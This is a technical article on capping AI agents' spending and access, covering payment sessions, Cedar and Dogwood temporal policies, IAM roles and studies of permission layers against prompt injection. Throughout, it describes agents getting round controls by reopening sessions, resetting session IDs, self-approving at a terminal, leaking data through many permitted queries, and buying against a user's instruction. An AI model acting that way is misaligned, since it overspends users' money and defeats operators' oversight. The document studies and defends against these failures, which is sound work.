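The 22 cases of bad cost tracking are harder. A cap relies on a count of what the agent has spent, so if a provider's usage report omits something, the software will return too much of the reservation. Khan notes that developers can avoid this by treating each reservation as fully spent. This is safe but wasteful, particularly when the reservation is five times the cost.

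An AgentCore payment session would have done little for most of these people, because they spent mainly on model tokens and needed a cap on their model bill instead.

### Where a cap can sit

Four kinds of control can limit an agent's spending from outside its code, and they differ in what they count:

| Control | What it counts | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet balance and permission | The user's money | Every payment from the wallet | Payments fail |
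| Payment session | Money paid through AgentCore | One session | AgentCore refuses further payments |
| Gateway rate limit | Requests, tokens or connections | One caller, tool or service | The gateway refuses calls for a while |
| Model provider's hard limit | The model bill | A project or a whole organisation, per month | The provider refuses requests |

The end user owns the wallet and puts money into it through the wallet provider's website. The user then separately permits the agent to spend that money. AgentCore supports two wallet providers, Coinbase and Privy, which call this feature Spend Permissions and Delegated Actions respectively. AWS emphasises that the user can withdraw the permission or the money at any time, which makes the wallet the only place where the user has final control over the spending.

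The wallet's balance is itself a cap. If a user puts $20 in the wallet, the agent can't spend more than that, however many sessions the developer creates. This limit is crude, and it protects the user only as long as they don't keep far more in the wallet than the task needs. For finer control during a task, Privy relies on AgentCore's session limits.

AgentCore's gateway rate limits count requests, tokens and connections, which don't convert to dollars at a fixed rate. A thousand tokens cost much more from a large model than from a small one, and a single request to a paid service might cost a cent or $50.

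A bigger problem with using rate limits to protect money is that, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, the gateway lets a request through if the rate-limit service is down or the gateway can't tell which caller the request belongs to. This makes sense for managing traffic, where a brief overload is better than an outage, but it is a poor property in a spending cap. AWS also warns against relying on rate limits alone for security. An operator can set a caller's rate to zero as an emergency stop, but the change can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway.

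A spending limit at the model provider covers every request billed to the account, including those from an agent that bypasses the gateway. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification without stopping requests, from a hard spend limit, which makes OpenAI refuse requests once the month's spending reaches the chosen amount.

OpenAI warns that spending can end up slightly over even the hard limit because enforcement isn't instantaneous. This is to be expected when the check relies on recorded spending. The excess hardly matters on a monthly bill of thousands of dollars, but a developer with a limit of a few dollars should leave some room for it.

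OpenAI lets customers set hard spending limits for a whole organisation and for individual projects, and both apply at once. Giving an agent its own project is therefore a simple way to cap its model costs. If the agent reaches the project's limit, OpenAI refuses only that project's requests, so the company's other software is unaffected.

OpenAI has changed whether project budgets block requests or only trigger alerts, so it is worth checking which kind an account has. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed new monthly project budgets because OpenAI promised on its settings page to reject requests above them. Later, a customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* set a $1 budget on a test project, exceeded it and received only a warning email. Another forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI wording from that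 period that called the budgets "soft spending thresholds". A developer who had set a budget under the old rules and never checked it again would have had only an alert while believing it was a cap. The cheapest test is to set a tiny limit and try to exceed it, as the customer with the $1 budget did.

### Two hundred sessions of $5

A $5 session limit applies to only one session, so if an application opens 200 sessions, its agents can spend $1,000 without breaking any limit. The overview in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes budget controls "at both user and agent levels", but the only spending limit a developer can set when creating a session is the total for that session. AgentCore records which user each session belongs to, but it has no session setting that adds up a user's spending across sessions.

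The number of sessions can grow in ordinary use. A session lasts eight hours at most, so an agent that runs continuously needs at least three a day. At $5 each, that comes to $15 a day and $450 over a 30-day month. An application that opens a new session for every conversation may open 200 in a morning.

When sessions are created automatically, it is easier to lose count of them. AWS's command-line tool has an `--auto-session` option that creates or reuses a session with a default limit. AWS's add-on for Strands, an open-source framework for building agents, pauses the agent when a payment fails and lets the application respond. The sample code in AWS's *Process a payment* responds to a missing session by supplying a new session ID and telling the agent to retry. That is reasonable for a missing session, but if a developer used the same response when a session ran out of money, the agent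 would get a new budget after each refusal, and the cap would no longer limit its total spending.

Someone therefore has to keep a total across sessions. The simplest method is to set a budget for all sessions together and subtract each session's full limit from it when the application creates the session. With a $100 budget, the application could open 20 sessions of $5 and would have to refuse the next one. When a session expires with $3 unspent, the application can return the $3 to the budget. This is the same inequality as before, applied to whole sessions instead of single calls, and it has the same drawback that money stays reserved for sessions that may never use it.

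A cap can also cover a period of time. Stantchev's software wraps the program that makes x402 payments and checks each payment against three limits before signing: a maximum per payment, a maximum per seller and a total for the past 24 hours. The 24-hour total keeps counting however many tasks the agent starts, and the per-payment maximum fills the other gap in AgentCore's sessions. Because the software runs inside the agent's own program, it stops a model from overspending by mistake, but not an attacker who can change the code or pay from the wallet by another route.

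How much an agent can spend in a short time also depends on how the limit's period is measured. If a monthly limit of $500 resets on the first, an agent can spend $500 on the last evening of January and another $500 after midnight. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this because each payment counts against it for a full day. Neither limit caps total spending, though. An agent limited to $20 in any 24 hours can still spend $600 in 30 days.

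## Running totals written into the policy itself

Neither a payment session nor a plain Cedar policy would stop the hundred $450 refunds. One way to stop them is to include a running total in the access policy, so that a single rule can cover both who is asking for a refund and how much the agent has already refunded.

### A counter kept by other software

The simplest design leaves Cedar as it is and passes it a number. Strands, the open-source agent framework, does this with a count of calls. As Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* explains, the framework builds a Cedar request before each tool call and adds a field for how many times the agent has successfully used that tool. This policy limits emails:

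```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.session.call_count < 5 };
```

Cedar only compares the call count with 5. The framework raises the count after each successful call and saves it with the agent's state, so reloading a session doesn't reset it. A developer can also write a function that adds other fields, such as the total spent so far, and set a dollar limit in the same way.

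According to the documentation, this policy refuses the fifth email. But if the count includes only emails already sent successfully, it is four when the policy checks the fifth, so that email should pass. Anyone who needs an exact limit should test the policy.

OpenFirma keeps its counters in a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside the agent and checks its outgoing calls. OpenFirma's *Policies* lists the fields the sidecar passes to Cedar, including the remaining budget and the number of actions in the session. To catch an agent that splits a large payment into small ones, OpenFirma's example uses running totals that other code calculates in advance. This keeps the check fast enough for OpenFirma's 200-microsecond limit, but the totals can miss the latest payment.

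In both systems, Cedar can't check whether the number is right, so the operator has to trust whatever keeps the counter. In Strands, the agent's own program keeps it. The language model can't edit the count by writing text, but a bug in the program could, and so could an agent that can run code there. OpenFirma's sidecar is better protected because it is a separate program, provided the agent has no other route to the outside.

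If a developer's function for adding fields fails to supply the count, Strands normally stops with an error. The developer can set it to refuse the call instead, or to let the call through. Letting it through is a bad choice for a spending limit, because the limit then isn't enforced whenever the count fails.

### How Dogwood adds up earlier calls

With Dogwood, the developer doesn't have to write a counter. AgentCore's policy engine records what happens to each tool call, and the rules refer to those records. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event:

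| Event | When AgentCore records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The gateway authorises a call | The tool's inputs |
| Response | The tool finishes successfully | The tool's inputs and outputs |
| Error | A policy denies the call, or the tool fails | The tool's inputs |

A condition about these events goes in a block marked `when temporal`. This rule, adapted from an AWS example, limits the total an agent can transfer in five minutes:

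```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"my-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (moved: Long). (
    (sum x for (x: Long), (p: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 5m (
        AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds"::request{
          input.amount: x, eventResource: resource
        } && tp(p)
      )
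    )) == moved && moved >= 3000
  )
};
```

`formerly within 5m` selects the transfer requests from the last five minutes, and `input.amount: x` takes the amount from each. `tp(p)` attaches a point in time, so two transfers of the same amount count as two. `sum` adds the amounts, and the rule's last line compares the total with 3,000. A similar rule with `count` in place of `sum` limits the number of transfers.

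Dogwood then works much like Strands. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood turns the temporal condition into a context field, fills in that field from the recorded events, and has Cedar make the decision without reading the history itself. The agent also needs a permit for transfers, as in plain Cedar.

Suppose the agent makes three transfers of 1,000 within five minutes. The total includes the request that the gateway is deciding:

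| Transfer | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 1,000 | Allow |
| Second 1,000 | 2,000 | Allow |
| Third 1,000 | 3,000 | Deny |

The gateway refuses the third transfer because the rule uses `>=`. With `>`, the agent could transfer exactly 3,000.

The five-minute window matters as much as the threshold. Once the first two transfers are more than five minutes old, they no longer count, and the agent can make two more. At that pace it could move 24,000 in an hour. A longer window would suit the runaway refunds better. A rule that forbids any refund that would take the day's total above $2,000 would allow the first four of the hundred $450 refunds and block the fifth, which would bring the total to $2,250.

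If the gateway authorises a transfer and the bank then rejects it, AgentCore records an error, but the earlier request event stays in the history. The failed transfer of 1,000 therefore counts towards the limit until it drops out of the window. An AgentCore payment session, by contrast, returns the reserved money when signing fails. Counting a failed transfer wastes part of the limit, but it is fairly safe because a tool can report an error after the money has moved.

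It is less clear whether a transfer that the policy refuses counts toward the running total. According to the documentation, AgentCore records a request event only for an authorised call, so the agent could still send 500 after its third transfer was refused. But AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes request events as covering every attempt, including denied ones. If that is right, a single mistaken request for a million dollars would block all further transfers until it left the window. Developers should test which description is correct before they rely on either.

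### Three transfers at once

A rule that adds up responses instead of requests fails when an agent makes several transfers at once, although it may look more accurate because it counts only transfers that succeeded.

In AWS's example, the cap is $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished. A rule that sums responses has none to count, so it allows all three and the agent moves $6,000. Changing one word makes the rule sum requests instead. The total is then $2,000 at the first transfer, $4,000 at the second and $6,000 at the third, so the rule refuses the third transfer.

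Request events work here like the reservations in a spending cap, and both require the system to decide one request at a time. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) confirms that a session can have only one authorisation request in progress. The Strands call counter lacks this protection. It rises only after a call succeeds, so it misses calls still running.

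Some rules have to check responses instead of requests. Suppose a rule forbids a transfer if another took place in the last minute. If the rule checks request events, the current transfer's own request will match, and every transfer will be blocked. In general, totals and rate limits should count requests, while rules about completed actions should check responses.

Rules written in ordinary English often don't specify whether a total counts attempted or completed actions. AWS's tool for translating English rules also produces Dogwood, and one of its examples blocks a transfer if the amount "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The tool's translation counts requests, which is the safer reading, but AWS advises people to say which they mean.

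### Tying a payment to a lookup or an approval

A history can also help with facts that the model would otherwise supply, such as the order date for a refund, because a Dogwood rule can compare an input with what another tool returned earlier.

AWS's main example is a transfer to an account. Under the rule, the gateway permits the transfer only if a balance lookup in the past hour returned the same account number. This blocks transfers to account numbers the model invented, and it makes an injected instruction to pay a stranger harder to carry out. But an agent that can look up any account can still look up the wrong one and then pay it.

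Approvals work the same way. One AWS rule forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge in the last 30 minutes. The rule matches the charge number, so approval for one charge doesn't cover another. But it doesn't match the amount or use up the approval, so the agent could refund the same charge several times within the 30 minutes.

Dogwood's `since` operator can limit an approval to one payment, with a rule that permits a transfer only if no transfer has finished since the latest approval. This has the same weakness as other rules based on responses, because two transfers that start together could both use the same approval. A careful rule would also check that the transfer matches the approved details, as another AWS example does when it ties an approved share sale to the particular stock and number of shares.

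AgentCore's `count` operator can't require two different people to approve a payment. It counts approvals without checking who gave them, so one person could approve twice.

Rules can also depend on earlier refusals. One AWS example blocks transfers for three minutes after a policy denies a balance lookup in the same session. That could help with an agent that responds to each refusal by trying something else, although a lookup denied because of an honest mistake would block transfers too.

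### What a policy session covers

A Dogwood rule on AgentCore checks only the history of one policy session. The application identifies the session by sending an ID with each request, and AgentCore keeps a separate history for each ID. A policy session is separate from the payment session that holds a spending cap. Developers create a payment session with its own request, while a policy session starts when the gateway first receives its ID.

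A new ID therefore resets every total to zero. AWS warns that such a limit "is not a security control against a determined caller", because the caller supplies the ID. The risk depends on who the caller is. If the application chooses the ID and the model can only write tool calls, the model can't reset its own total. But an agent that runs its own code and contacts the gateway directly could generate a new ID whenever it reached the limit.

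AgentCore closes this gap for agents hosted on its own service, Runtime. The user's application sends the ID once, and AgentCore carries it from step to step in a signed token. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, programs along the way can't change it. Agents hosted elsewhere don't get this protection automatically.

AWS's pages conflict on what happens when a request has no ID. According to the August 2026 launch article, AgentCore generates one. According to the documentation, it doesn't, and the request fails if the gateway has any temporal policies. If the gateway generated a new ID each time, an agent could avoid a cap by leaving the ID out.

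The session ID also determines what the total covers. AWS recommends a new ID for each conversation, but a user with a $100 limit per session could then spend $500 over five conversations. For a daily budget, the application can use the same ID for everything a user does. The policy check then has to process that user's calls one at a time, which is why AWS recommends narrow sessions. AgentCore also ties each session to the user's login, so two users with the same ID still have separate totals. On a gateway without logins, everyone who uses the same ID shares one history.

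Changing a policy also resets totals. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that when an operator adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the sessions in progress, and the next session starts with an empty history. Suppose an agent has moved $55,000 by noon under a $60,000 daily limit, and an operator then lowers the limit to $40,000. The total returns to zero, so the agent can move almost $40,000 more that day.

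The longest window is 24 hours, so AgentCore can't enforce a weekly or monthly budget this way. Each policy can contain up to three temporal operators, and each policy engine can hold up to 25 temporal policies.

The history also covers only what passes through the gateway. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox for agents on a developer's own computer, records more. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it sends the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through checks that share one Dogwood history. A rule can limit a payment service to $100 a day, or block web requests after the agent has read a customer file, no matter which program read the file. This takes much more code, and Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the sandbox's design, acknowledges that bugs in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

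A list of past events still doesn't record which event led to which. One AWS rule for a healthcare agent forbids all outside messages once the agent has read a patient's record, even a message that has nothing to do with the patient. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that records events as a graph that links each message or tool call to the earlier ones it depended on. Its rules can follow information through several agents. This would allow finer rules about leaks, but a simple list is enough for a spending limit because the total doesn't depend on why the agent made each payment.

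### What happens to formal analysis

Cedar's analysis tools can't check temporal conditions, so an author who adds them to a policy can no longer use the tools to prove that a new version of a rule is stricter than the old one, or that a set of rules never allows a certain kind of request. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. Adding history to Cedar itself would have removed a guarantee that many users rely on from Cedar policies in general. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so developers can keep their existing rules and add temporal ones only where they need them.

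The loss matters because temporal rules are easy to get wrong. AWS's launch article sets out rules for a private bank's trading agent, including a $60,000 limit on total trades per session. The sample rule for that limit adds up a cost from price lookups, not from trades. Even if it added up the trades, it wouldn't enforce the limit alongside the other sample rules, because it is a permit, and in Cedar one matching permit is enough to allow a request. Another sample rule permits any trade under $25,000 without approval, so an agent that had already traded $60,000 could still make a $15,000 trade.

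The fix is to write the cap as a forbid rule, as in the 3,000 example, or to put every condition into a single permit rule. The same article has a rule meant to let the agent trade only in a portfolio it has looked up, but the code compares customer profile numbers, so it doesn't check the portfolio.

The older, simpler design, in which outside code passes a counter to Cedar, has the advantage that analysis could have found the mistake with the permits. The total would be an ordinary number in the request, so the solver could search for any trade that the policies allow when that number is $60,000 or more. It would have found the $15,000 trade. The solver still couldn't prove that the counter was right, but it could check every decision based on it.

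AWS still checks Dogwood policies for valid syntax and for names that match the tools. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a different kind of analysis from AWS, in preview since December 2026, that looks for conflicting rules and can deploy approved policies to AgentCore or Strands Box. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* adds that Greenlight searches for a combination of tool calls that breaks a rule. If it finds none, it has proved that no combination does, but only for the rules and system that the company has modelled. Greenlight could restore part of what is lost with Dogwood, although it isn't yet clear how well it handles running totals.

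### When a separate cap is better

Dogwood's main advantage over a separate cap is that it works with any tool that takes an amount as an input. It can limit refunds, bank transfers and share trades, none of which count towards a payment session. It can also set different totals for different people. One rule could let a junior adviser trade $10,000 a day, and another could allow a senior adviser $60,000. A payment session has one total and doesn't distinguish between tools.

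A separate cap is better for purchases whose price isn't among the inputs. An agent learns the price of a paid web page only after requesting the page, so AWS's cumulative rule, which adds up inputs, couldn't count that price. A payment session checks its cap later, when the price is known.

A separate cap is also harder to undo by accident. It still applies if someone writes a careless permit, and changing an access policy doesn't reset it. Its total resets only when the application creates a new payment session.

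Running Dogwood outside AWS's services takes more work. AWS intends the open-source interpreter for testing, not for production. InfoQ points out that a production system needs trustworthy timestamps, proof of each event's origin, and storage that protects the history and separates each customer's events. Rules can also take longer to evaluate as the history grows. For a company that only wants to limit an agent to $50 a day, a small counter that reserves money before each payment would be much easier to build.

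A firm limit on refunds is probably best placed in the refund system itself. That system already records every refund, whichever session or agent requested it, so a new session ID doesn't reset the total. A Dogwood rule that checks requests first is still useful because it can stop a runaway agent early and require approval for larger refunds.

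## Both checks on one tool call

A paid tool call should run only if the access policy permits it and the payment session has enough money and time left. Three conditions have to hold together:

- at least one permit matches the request, and no forbid does
- spent + reserved + largest possible charge ≤ cap
- the expiry time hasn't passed

On AgentCore, two services check these conditions at different moments. Suppose an agent wants market data from a paid tool behind the gateway. The purchase takes four steps, pieced together here from AWS's guide to processing payments:

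1. The agent calls the tool, and the gateway evaluates the policy.
2. If the policy permits the call, the gateway forwards it, and the seller replies with the 402 status code and a price.
3. A plugin in the agent's program sends the seller's payment details to AgentCore payments, which checks the session and signs the payment.
4. The plugin repeats the call with the proof of payment attached, and the seller delivers the data.

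If the repeated call also goes through the gateway, the gateway evaluates the policy twice for one purchase. A Dogwood rule that counts requests would then probably count each purchase as two, so a limit of ten calls an hour might allow only five purchases.

The payment request in step 3 doesn't go through the gateway. Only the agent's own program connects the permitted call to the payment. A program with permission to pay could request an AgentCore payment to any wallet address, and the session would check only the amount and the time.

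### Why the policy check comes first

The order of the checks matters because the budget check reserves money as well as reading data. Suppose a session has $6 left and the agent sends two $4 calls at once, one forbidden and one permitted. If the budget check came first, the forbidden call could reserve $4 and leave too little for the permitted one. The policy check would then refuse the forbidden call, and neither would run. Running the policy check first stops the forbidden call before it can reserve any money.

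The session also can't check a price until the seller names one, and by then the agent has already sent the seller a request, which may have exposed private data. AWS's *agents-pay*, a package of instructions and scripts that lets a coding agent pay for web content, therefore checks the destination before it opens any connection. It also refuses requests with a body, because a body could carry a user's data to any site.

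Payments are hard to reverse, which is another reason to check permission first. *Pay with confidence* (Duffy and Shadab, 2026) describes a system that Solv Labs, Duffy's company, built on AgentCore payments. The system's policy engine must produce a decision before any payment goes ahead, and the AgentCore session then applies its own cap regardless of that decision. Each transaction takes under four seconds, of which the policy check and its signed record take less than one. All payments so far had ended in approval or review, and the path that refuses a payment had passed only unit tests. The case is good evidence that checking first is fast enough, but it doesn't show how many bad payments the system would stop.

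### The amount checked must be the amount paid

AgentCore takes the amount, the currency and the recipient's wallet address in one request, then checks and signs that same request, so the amount can't change between the budget check and the payment. The amount in AWS's example is 100000, which means ten cents, because amounts in the stablecoin USDC are in millionths of a dollar.

Because the same number is worth different amounts in different currencies, the AWS package lists the exact tokens the agent may pay with, so a seller can't substitute a worthless token with a similar name. The package also checks the recipient's address against an approved list. This prevents a permitted call from leading to a payment to an unapproved recipient, as long as the agent can't reach the payment service another way.

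A policy limit on a tool's input is a reliable limit on spending only if the tool pays exactly the amount entered. Suppose a policy permits purchases of up to $4, and the payment tool adds a 10% fee to the amount the model enters. If the model enters $4, the policy would allow the call and the tool would pay $4.40. A payment session would count $4.40, because it checks the payment itself.

Each payment authorisation must also be tied to a single purchase, or a thief could reuse an authorisation for one $4 purchase to make another. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, therefore requires each authorisation to refer to a particular checkout. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker.

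### When one of the services is down

If the policy engine or the payment service is unavailable, the call should fail. When the policy engine is down, the gateway should refuse the call before it contacts the seller. When the payment service is down, the agent gets no proof of payment, so the seller withholds the data. In both cases the agent loses some work but spends no money.

AWS's payment package follows this rule by refusing every payment until an operator writes a policy file. It also returns different codes for refusals and unexpected failures, so that the agent's software doesn't keep retrying a payment that the rules will refuse again.

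A lost reply is harder to handle because the payment service may have signed the payment just before the connection dropped. If the system releases the reserved money, later payments may push spending over the cap. The system should keep the money reserved while the agent's program retries with the same token.

A layer can also be off while everything appears to work. On AWS's AgentCore, operators can set each policy separately to active or log-only, and a forbid policy in log-only mode blocks nothing. Before relying on either layer, an operator should test it with a call that the layer ought to refuse.

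### A $10 session, minute by minute

Suppose a developer creates a payment session that has a $10 cap and expires after 30 minutes. The policy permits the agent to use one market-data service and nothing else.

| Minute | Call | Policy | Payment session | Result | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 of market data | Permits | $4 fits within $10 | Runs | $6 |
| 5 | Data from another service | Refuses | Not reached | Refused | $6 |
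| 9 | $4 of market data | Permits | $4 fits within $6 | Runs | $2 |
| 14 | $4 of market data | Permits | $4 is more than $2 | Refused | $2 |
| 31 | $1 of market data | Permits | Enough money, but expired | Refused | $2 |

The agent spends $8 in total. The refusal in minute 5 costs nothing, and the other service never receives the request. In minute 14, the gateway forwards the call because the session can't refuse until the seller has quoted a price. The agent pays nothing for this call, but the seller has seen the agent's request.

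Each refusal needs a different response. Someone would have to change the policy to allow the call in minute 5. In minute 14, the agent could still buy something for $2 or less. In minute 31, it needs a new session to buy anything, whatever the price. According to AWS, an operator can build a dashboard that separates policy refusals from exhausted budgets.

The policy in this example works only if the data service is a separate tool on the gateway. Coinbase offers a catalogue of more than 23,000 paid resources through three tools, one of which forwards calls to whichever resource the agent chooses. A policy that permits this tool by name permits the whole catalogue. To allow only one service, the policy would also have to check the input that identifies it.

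### Which faults each layer stops

| Fault | Access policy | Spending cap | Expiry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Stops it | Doesn't, if the agent can afford it | Doesn't |
| Wrong caller | Stops it | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| One oversized payment | Only if the amount is an input | Only if it exceeds the money left | Doesn't |
| Loop of small payments | Not in plain Cedar | Stops it when the money runs out | Stops it eventually |
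| Late use | Only with a rule about time | Doesn't | Stops late payments |

Of the cases in the table, the two checks protect least against an oversized payment. If the market-data service had charged $9 in minute 2, the policy would have permitted the call without checking the price, and the payment would have gone through because $9 is within the session's $10 cap.

The AWS package fills this gap by requiring a maximum for each payment. The examples in its instructions set that maximum at five cents and the session limit at $1. An agent would have to make at least 20 payments to reach the session limit, which also gives someone more time to notice a problem.

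The expiry time stops only payments, so after minute 30 the agent can still call every free tool the policy permits. A developer who wants the agent to stop altogether also has to put an end time in the policy.

### How independent the two limits are

AWS calls the two controls "orthogonal levers", which fits this example fairly well. Passing one check doesn't imply passing the other, since the policy refused the call in minute 5 even though it was within the cap, and the call in minute 14 was permitted but would have exceeded the cap. Either limit can also be changed without changing the other. With a cap of $20, the third $4 purchase would have gone through, but the policy would still have refused the call to the other service.

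The access policy and the spending cap are set separately, but changing the policy can change which calls the cap blocks. Suppose the developer permits the other service too, and it charges $3. The agent now has only $3 of its unchanged $10 cap left after minute 5, so the cap blocks the $4 purchase in minute 9, which went through before. Anyone who adds a paid tool to a policy should check whether the budget still covers the rest of the task.

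The claim weakens further when a policy checks amounts, as AWS's $500 refund rule does. If a policy limits purchases to $3, raising the session's cap from $10 to $100 won't let the agent make a $4 purchase. If the policy also keeps a running total in Dogwood, the company has two separate spending limits, which may count different things. A developer who raises only one may not understand why the agent is still blocked.

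Some research systems combine the two checks. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, which tracks an agent's history, permissions and budgets together, and ToolFence, which checks where sensitive inputs came from and whether calls stay within their budgets. A combined checker could enforce a rule such as "no purchase above $3 once half the budget is gone". AgentCore's policy engine can't apply that rule directly because it can't read a payment session's balance. But a bug in a combined checker could disable both limits.

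The most serious exception is the permission to create a budget. If the agent in the example could open its own sessions, it could get around the refusal in minute 14 by opening a new session with another $10 cap. The cap therefore depends on an access rule that limits who may set it, even if the gateway's policy contains no rules about money.

### Keeping the budget away from the spender

AWS handles this with roles in Identity and Access Management (IAM), its general system for permissions. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* divides the work as follows:

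| Role | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Administrator | Set up the payment service and its connections to wallet providers |
| Agent developer | Create wallets and payment sessions, but not pay |
| Payment execution | Pay from an existing session and read its balance |
| Service role | Fetch the wallet provider's credentials while the service runs |

The developer role can set a budget of any size, but it is explicitly banned from making payments, and in IAM, as in Cedar, an explicit ban overrides any permission. The execution role can pay but can't create a session. An attacker who takes over the agent gets only the execution role, and so can spend no more than the budgets of existing sessions allow.

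The page described four roles in August 2026 and now describes a "five-role" model. The fifth entry is the administrator's permission to subscribe to Coinbase's wallets, so the separation between budget and spending hasn't changed.

As AWS says, no single role as written can both raise a budget and spend against it, but a person or program that may take on both roles can use one after the other. In AWS's examples, any identity in the company's account can take on either role if its own permissions allow it. An operator therefore has to check who can take on each role as well as what each role allows. The sample execution role also covers every payment manager in the account, so it doesn't tie an agent to its own session.

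AWS warns developers not to give one role permission both to create sessions and to pay. But its guide to connecting the Coinbase catalogue includes an agent with `auto_session=True`, which makes the agent's own program open a session. Unless the developer arranges a separate role for that step, the program's role needs both permissions. The setting is convenient for a demonstration but a poor choice for an agent with real money.

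The AWS payment package requires human approval between the two roles. Someone has to type "approve" at a terminal to create a session, and no option skips the prompt. AWS admits that an agent running in the user's own terminal could type the word itself, so the prompt is only a backup. The IAM roles still apply if the agent gets around the package's code.

### Do permission layers stop attacks?

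In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested a permission layer on two sets of tasks in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent. The layer, AgentCap, checks each tool call and issues a signed token for each one it approves. In its banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already have permission to look up the balance, and the recipient can't come solely from untrusted text such as an email. By default, an agent loses the right to change anything after two suspicious calls, and AgentCap cuts it off after three.

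The larger tests used AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and InjecAgent, with 1,054. The last two columns give the share of users' own tasks that the agent finished while under attack.

| Tasks and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks finished without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
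| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks finished on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4, and on InjecAgent by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. Some attacks that still worked on GPT-4o needed only a misleading written reply, which a check on tool calls can't catch. Others used inputs or data fields that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted.

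The results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze them before the tests. A company rarely has a full list of what its users will ask for. They also ran each test only once. They compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy for each task. With no attacks, GPT-4o agents finished 68.0% of tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. Tasks under Progent often failed because the generated rules didn't account for some legitimate inputs and blocked them.

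A smaller test illustrates the difference between permissions and caps. In one scenario with three malicious calls, AgentCap blocked all three and let the legitimate work finish. A simpler system, which limited only how long the agent could act and how many calls it could make, let eight calls through before its allowance ran out. It could not tell malicious calls from legitimate ones, the fault listed in the "wrong tool" row of the table of faults.

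In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a checkpoint that uses Cedar to decide whether a tool call may run. The checkpoint also removes from the tool's results any records and fields that the agent shouldn't see. The researchers work at Redpanda, a data company that uses a fuller version of the system.

Four models attempted 71 tasks on imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two widely used business systems, for a total of 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% with only written rules in the prompt and 0.2% with the checkpoint added. The reduction is 41.2 percentage points when groups of similar tasks, which varied in size, count equally.

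Millstone and colleagues also had another model attack the agent on 20 of the tasks and change its approach after each reply. The attacks succeeded in 173 of 231 completed runs without the checkpoint and 2 of 227 with it. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, although the attacking model didn't know how the checkpoint worked.

With the checkpoint, the share of requests fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the requests that agents fulfilled without it involved something forbidden. The share fulfilled safely, as judged by a language model, rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The study can't show how often the checkpoint would interfere with ordinary work, because only five of the 71 tasks were ones it should have left alone. Agents finished 90% of the trials on those five.

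One comparison supports checking a tool call before it runs. Millstone and colleagues tried a second model that reviewed the agent's messages after the tools had finished. With the same agent model, 58.6% of trials with this reviewer failed, compared with none under the checkpoint. The reviewer could hide a bad answer, but it couldn't undo a change or remove data the agent had already read. Reviewing a payment after the agent has sent it would also be too late to stop it.

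The checkpoint had trouble with harm spread over several permitted calls. In one trial, the agent couldn't read a hidden email address, but it could ask how many records matched parts of it, so it narrowed the address down by trying one fragment after another. Each query was allowed, as was each of the hundred $450 refunds. Millstone and colleagues suggest a limit on such queries that takes earlier ones into account, but they didn't test one.

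Neither study measured spending. AgentCap's "budget" is a number of calls, so one call that sends $5 counts the same as one that sends $5,000. Millstone and colleagues designed a rule for cumulative limits, but the software they tested never ran it. Khan's tests of spending caps measured cost but didn't include an access policy. A test of both limits together would need to report how much money an attacker obtained, since an attack success rate counts a five-cent theft the same as the loss of the whole budget.

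## Harmful actions that pass both checks

In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The agent already has permission, perhaps from weeks earlier, to shop with the user's account, and the shirt is within budget. The retailer's record of the order, the agent company's record of the instruction and the payment service's record of the charge may all be accurate. But neither an access policy nor a spending cap can enforce the instruction not to buy, because it exists only in the conversation with the agent.

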